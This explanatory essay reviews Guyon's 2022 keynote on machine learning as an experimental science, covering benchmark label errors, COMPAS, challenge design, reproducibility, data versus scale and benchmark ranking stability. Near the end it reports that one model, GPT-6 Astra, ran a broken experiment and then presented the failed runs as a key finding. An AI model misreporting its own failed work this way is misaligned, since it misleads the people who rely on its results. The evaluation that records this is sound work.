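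Errors in the test set can change which model ranks highest. Contentsquare describes another 2021 study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which found wrong labels in commonly used test sets and corrected them. More complex models still beat simpler ones on the full corrected sets, but the simpler models did better on the examples that had needed correction. In some cases, about 6% wrong labels in a test set would have been enough to reverse the ranking.

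Correcting labels is harder when nobody knows the right answer. Some US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica compiled data, including criminal records and demographic details, on people COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset became perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers would train a model to predict reoffending, apply a method meant to make it fairer, and report the result.

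In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao and colleagues objected that researchers can learn little about criminal justice from such results. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists their reasons. The most basic is that the labels do not measure what researchers want to predict, because the dataset records contact with the justice system and not crime itself. Suppose 40 out of 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 30 from one group and 15 from the other. A model that matches the records perfectly will rate the first group as twice as risky, and there is no reliable record of who reoffended to correct it. The data on race are also unreliable, other inputs carry racial bias, and the way outcomes enter the dataset skews the sample.

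ProPublica had also made a simpler mistake. To measure reoffending within two years, a researcher should include only people whose records cover two years. ProPublica applied this rule to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had. In an invented example, 100 defendants have full two-year records, and 40 of them (40%) reoffended. Another 50 have shorter records, and 10 of them have already reoffended. ProPublica's method would drop the 40 with shorter records who had not reoffended but keep the 10 who had, making the rate 50 out of 110, or 45%. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* notes that researchers had apparently used the data for years without checking how ProPublica had processed them.

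*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) credits COMPAS with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, but repeats others' advice not to use it to demonstrate new methods. This advice is hard to follow. *Beyond Incompatibility*, for example, accepts the criticisms of COMPAS but still reports results on it, because its method improves on an earlier one that was tested there. A flawed benchmark can therefore stay in use because earlier results depend on it. The case supports Guyon's point about time spent on understanding problems, since working on the model would not have revealed what was wrong with the labels.

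### Which method won, and why

These studies are good evidence that machine learning researchers depend on shared data and often handle it badly. But sharing data does not make a field experimental, since ranking methods on the same data does not show which of the winner's changes mattered. The attendee recorded a similar objection, "A benchmark does not test hypotheses," at a separate panel during the conference.

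Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, distinguish between gaining understanding through rigorous experiments and building a system that predicts accurately. A benchmark score measures success at the second. Suppose a mushroom contest's winner scores 88%, against 80% for last year's model, after switching to a new network and correcting the training labels. The ranking contains only those two scores. An experimenter would also run the two missing combinations:

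| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | 80% | 87% |
| New network | 81% | 88% |

In this invented case, seven of the eight points come from the labels, although the winner might well have written a paper about the network. If both missing scores had been 80%, neither change would have helped without the other. Two extra runs are enough to tell these cases apart, but a leaderboard gives entrants no reason to do them. Explaining why the corrected labels helped would still require a further hypothesis and another test.

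The best reply on Guyon's behalf is that a benchmark can be an experiment if its makers design it as one. She did this in her 2003 challenge by planting useless features in the data. *OmniPrint* (2021), which she wrote with Haozhe Sun and Wei-Wei Tu, describes a program that generates images of printed characters. A user can set "nuisance parameters", which change how a character looks without changing which character it is. A researcher can therefore vary one kind of distortion, hold the rest fixed and see when a model begins to fail. *OmniPrint-MD-5-bis* (Sun, 2021) describes one resulting dataset, with 28,240 images of 706 characters.

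Frank Hutter, another collaborator on the keynote, had helped build a similar tool for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) lets researchers separately control several things that make a task hard, such as how long a reward is delayed. If a program's performance collapses when only the delay increases, the researcher has found a weakness that a single overall score would hide. However, the tasks are artificial, so the finding may not carry over to realistic ones.

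*A non-exhaustive review of medical and biology datasets/benchmark*, Richard's page on the preparatory site, includes CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins that its organisers call a "community wide experiment". Every two years, entrants submit predictions for proteins whose measured shapes are not yet public, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. In the fourteenth round, nearly 100 groups submitted more than 67,000 models for 90 targets. Gustavo Stolovitzky, who contributed to the page, pointed out that CASP differs from ImageNet because the organisers reveal the answers after each round. The next round needs new proteins, so nobody can tune a method to the old test set.

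CASP shows that the panel's objection is too broad. The claim that a method can predict the shape of a protein that is new to it is a hypothesis, and a blind contest like CASP can refute it. But such a contest alone cannot identify which part of a method made it succeed. To find that out, researchers need the controlled variation that OmniPrint and MDP Playground provide.

The records do not show whether Guyon made this case on stage. The case does make her title defensible as a description of what well-designed benchmarks allow, and the word "becoming" is compatible with a field that still has far to go. The title is harder to defend as a description of machine learning in general in 2022, because the studies that she and Vanschoren selected mostly document researchers who reused convenient datasets, tested on few of them and did not ask where the labels came from.

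## Reception and later evidence, 2022 to 2026

Few reactions to Guyon's keynote are on record. The warmest came from Mihaela van der Schaar's lab, which itself works on data-centric AI. The lab called the talk "fascinating" in *Inspiration Exchange #23* (2022), its announcement of an online session with Guyon as guest. Bedorf reports in *Inspiration Exchange* that more than 120 people joined that session, held on 13 December 2022 and centred on a roundtable with Guyon. Neither the praise nor the attendance is good evidence of how people at NeurIPS received the keynote, because hosts usually praise their guests and the audience had come for data-centric AI in general. Chelebian (2022), a doctoral student attending NeurIPS for the first time, listed the talk among six keynotes without commenting on any of them.

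The keynote's influence is just as hard to trace. *DMLR*, which Guyon co-wrote, lists four activities that led up to a 2023 workshop on data-centric research. The keynote is not among them, although the list ends with "and others". Later developments can help show whether Guyon was right, but they are not evidence that the talk caused them.

### Guyon's later work

Guyon gave a keynote at that workshop, *Towards Data-Centric AutoML*, on 29 July 2023 in Honolulu, during the machine learning conference ICML. AutoML is software that chooses a model and its settings automatically, usually for a dataset that someone has already prepared. Guyon proposed "AutoML+", which would also search for data, define the task and prepare the data. She also proposed a peer-reviewed journal to which AI agents would contribute. AutoML+ extends her 2022 argument, because if data scientists spend most of their time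 on data and problem definition, automating that work would save the most time. By October 2025, Vanschoren was demonstrating Eclair, a tool that lets a language model find, load and analyse datasets and build simple models from them.

Guyon has also been editing a book on competitions and benchmarks with Pavao and Viegas. One chapter, *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2025), sorts the scientific questions behind a challenge into five kinds. The mushroom questions below are invented examples.

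| Kind | Question for the mushroom club | Challenge cited in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | Is Model A better than Model B? | Agnostic Learning vs. Prior Knowledge: does knowing the subject help entrants prepare the data? |
| What | Which features go with poison? | Higgs Boson: what can entrants find in particle physics data? |
| Why | Does damp soil cause darker caps? | Cause-effect pairs: which of two variables influences the other? |
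| How | Which route should a forager take? | Learning to Run a Power Network: how can a program move electricity without damaging equipment? |
| What for | In which regions does the model fail? | Jigsaw Unintended Bias: can a model detect toxic comments without bias against particular groups? |

They advise organisers to choose one main question, but add that this is commonly how well any model can predict from the dataset, and the answer does not necessarily explain why the winner won. The challenge on prior knowledge comes closer to an experiment because its organisers set out to compare two ways of preparing data.

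The chapter also explains how to choose datasets that separate good methods from bad ones. The organisers first run several standard methods and rescale the scores so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. They estimate the intrinsic difficulty, the error that no method can remove, by subtracting the best score from 1. The modelling difficulty is the gap between the best and worst scores. Suppose the scores run from 0.40 to 0.95 on one dataset and from 0.55 to 0.60 on another. The ratio of modelling to intrinsic difficulty is 0.55/0.05 = 11 for the first and 0.05/0.40 = 0.125 for the second, so the first is far more useful for a contest. Escalante and colleagues suggest finding such datasets through an "inverted challenge", in which the organisers submit datasets and the methods stay fixed.

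### Frictionless reproducibility

In the tutorial that accompanies the book, Guyon adopts the statistician David Donoho's thesis that some fields of computational research are reaching "frictionless reproducibility", where anyone can build on another group's work almost immediately. This requires three practices that took decades to mature: sharing data, sharing code and competing in open challenges.

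Each practice removes a different delay. With the data and code, a researcher can download the leading program, confirm its score within hours, change one part and run it again. The challenge provides an agreed test of whether the change helped. Without the code, the researcher would have to rewrite the program from its description and might get a different score for reasons nobody can identify. On this account, the field moves quickly because each attempt takes little time and effort, even if many would make poor experiments on their own.

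Guyon then lists obstacles to reproducible science: private code, private data, biased data, the cost of experiments, restricted access to trained models, leaderboard overfitting and the failure to report negative results. Several of these are especially serious for the largest language models. *DMLR* noted in 2023 that the data behind models such as OpenAI's had become so valuable that it routinely stayed closed. This supports Guyon's view that data matters, but it harms a science that relies on sharing data.

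Open data can also make a test unreliable. Escalante and colleagues warn that the public data used to pre-train a model may already include a well-known dataset, and they advise organisers to use fresh data for the final ranking.

Since 2025, NeurIPS has required authors in its dataset track to host their data and describe it in Croissant, a machine-readable format that already covered about 700,000 datasets by Vanschoren's count. The new rules respond to datasets having become inaccessible. The track has also been renamed "Evaluations & Datasets" on NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page, which puts evaluation first.

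Attempts to repeat published work are still much less common. The ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announces 16 accepted papers. The challenge is now an official track at NeurIPS, whose main programme has thousands of papers.

### Scale, algorithms and data

Guyon also argued in her abstract that ever bigger data and deeper networks were not a sustainable way to make progress. Progress has since sped up by at least one measure, pretraining loss. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text piece by piece. Its loss on each piece is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large sample. The exponential of the average is the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

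In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell by about 2% a year at first and then by about 14%. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the test data is private.

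The fall in loss alone does not show that scale was responsible, because better algorithms and data also lower the loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations each, including some that were the most capable of their time. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many of them had used far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

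Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if laboratories need much of their compute for experiments, since finding one better algorithm may take many trial runs. If so, frontier research has become more experimental, as Guyon's title suggests, but few people can afford the experiments.

Estimates often combine algorithmic progress with progress in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two. They took published recipes for building and training a model, and public collections of text, for the years from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of recipe and text. The same kind of design would have shown why the winner of the invented mushroom contest won. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions,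 because they could not fairly compare the losses of models trained on different text.

With 10¹⁹ operations per model, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. A model trained on the 2025 text therefore needs a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. The two gains were largely independent, and adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

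A rough calculation suggests that the gain came mainly from choosing text better, though the later collections were also far larger than the 2019 one. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), so at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations uses about 6 billion tokens. If Patel and Han's models were near that ratio, even the 2019 collection, with about 9 billion tokens, had enough text. That collection used web pages that enough Reddit users had upvoted, while later collections used a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

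This is the clearest support for Guyon's emphasis on data, but it comes from small training runs of about 10¹⁹ operations. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering may even hurt large models by leaving so little text that they have to be trained on it repeatedly. Patel and Han also point out that judging by efficiency undervalues work on models, much of which went into making very large training runs possible.

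Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives another reason not to treat algorithms as an alternative to scale. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a design that uses only part of the network for each input improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold at 10²⁵. A laboratory that stopped scaling would miss most of that gain. Guyon was right that developers would need more than scale, but the evidence does not show that they could have succeeded without it.

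### Rankings that replicate

Guyon's title also describes machine learning as becoming an experimental science, and one test of an experimental result is whether it holds on new data. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that benchmark rankings often hold on new data even when the scores do not. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but models that did better on the original images generally did better on the new ones too.

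Hardt's group then made a dataset, ImageNot, that resembled ImageNet only in its size and number of categories. They chose images from a web crawl solely by the text of the captions, which left many labels wrong. They trained the best-known designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, and the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet. Each design's relative improvement on earlier ones also carried over, according to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

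This result is awkward for anyone who equates good data with clean data. A short calculation shows why random errors in the test labels can be harmless. Suppose each edible-or-poisonous label is wrong with probability ε, regardless of the photograph. A model with true accuracy a will then have a measured accuracy of

(1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

A model's measured accuracy rises with its true accuracy as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With 10% errors, models with true accuracies of 90% and 88% score 82% and 80.4%, so both scores are too low but the ranking is unchanged. Hardt's group proved a related result: when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect only one label per example and use the remaining effort to label more examples. The calculation fails if the errors follow a pattern that one model has learned to copy. Vanschoren likewise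 observed in 2025 that noise does not seem to matter but biases do.

Hardt does not expect this stability to last with language models. Developers train them on much of the internet, so a weaker model may outscore a stronger one because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

Combining many tasks into one ranking creates a further problem. Suppose Model A beats Model B on three tasks out of five, and the benchmark ranks models by their average place. A leads with an average of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then a weaker model, C, is added and comes last on the three tasks A wins but second on the two B wins. A's average worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

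Models are also becoming too good for people to grade. When developers use one model to judge another, the judge favours its own answers. Statistical corrections based on a few human labels help, but if the model being judged is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

### Exploratory and confirmatory research

A stable ranking might still come from a poor experiment. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper*, argue that most empirical research in machine learning is exploratory, but that researchers present it as confirmatory. Exploratory research looks for patterns that suggest hypotheses, while confirmatory research tests an existing hypothesis. If a mushroom club tries many models and notices that one does well on photographs taken in the rain, its finding is exploratory, and the club would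 need new photographs to confirm it.

Like Drummond, Herrmann and colleagues distrust the comparisons in papers that introduce a new method, because the inventors choose the datasets and have an incentive to make their method look best. They cite a neutral study of methods for predicting survival, in which almost any method could reach almost any rank, depending on the choice of datasets, the measure of success and the way of combining results.

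The survival study's finding concerns a different kind of comparison from Hardt's, so the two do not necessarily conflict. ImageNot kept the task, the number of categories and the measure of success the same, and tested designs from a decade of large improvements. The survival study varied the terms of the comparison. Rankings probably replicate when the methods differ a lot and everyone agrees on how to compare them. Often neither condition holds when a new paper claims a slight improvement over rival methods.

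Herrmann and colleagues saw the Datasets and Benchmarks track as an encouraging first step, but thought new places to publish would not be enough. They agreed with an earlier complaint that reviewers expect an experimental paper to improve an application or supply a theory, even when its purpose is to understand something.

In May 2026, Diaz-Rodriguez was still making a similar complaint in *Position*, and proposed judging research by its ideas. Under this proposal, the researcher states an idea about how a system works, derives a "signature" (a pattern that should appear if the idea is right), and designs an experiment to look for it. The experiment should include a control, a change that ought to have no effect.

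One of the paper's examples involves the wide empty strip of Guyon's support vector machine. Mathematicians had proved that ordinary training pushes certain simple models towards the widest strip, although nobody programs it to do so. If the same holds for deep networks, the strip should keep widening even after a network classifies every training example correctly. Lyu and Li tracked its width in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, another image collection, and saw it grow, which was informative whether or not the networks set a record.

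Such examples show that machine learning researchers already run hypothesis-driven experiments. Diaz-Rodriguez felt the need to defend this work, which suggests that the field still rewards other kinds, although a position paper cannot establish how common either is.

### Equal on benchmarks, unequal at work

The research group Epoch AI has compared benchmark results with its own daily work. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, which can hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a 164. Astra's lead was larger in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

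*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch then gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to employees, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In one of its failures, Astra ran an experiment that allowed the tested models too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then reported those failed runs as a key finding about the models' abilities.

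The next versions of the two models were also roughly level on the index, but no longer on the tasks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, a gap that an employer could not have predicted from the index. Neither model met the standard for employees. However, the tasks come from a single organisation and the October round had only 11, so a few unusual tasks could account for much of the difference.
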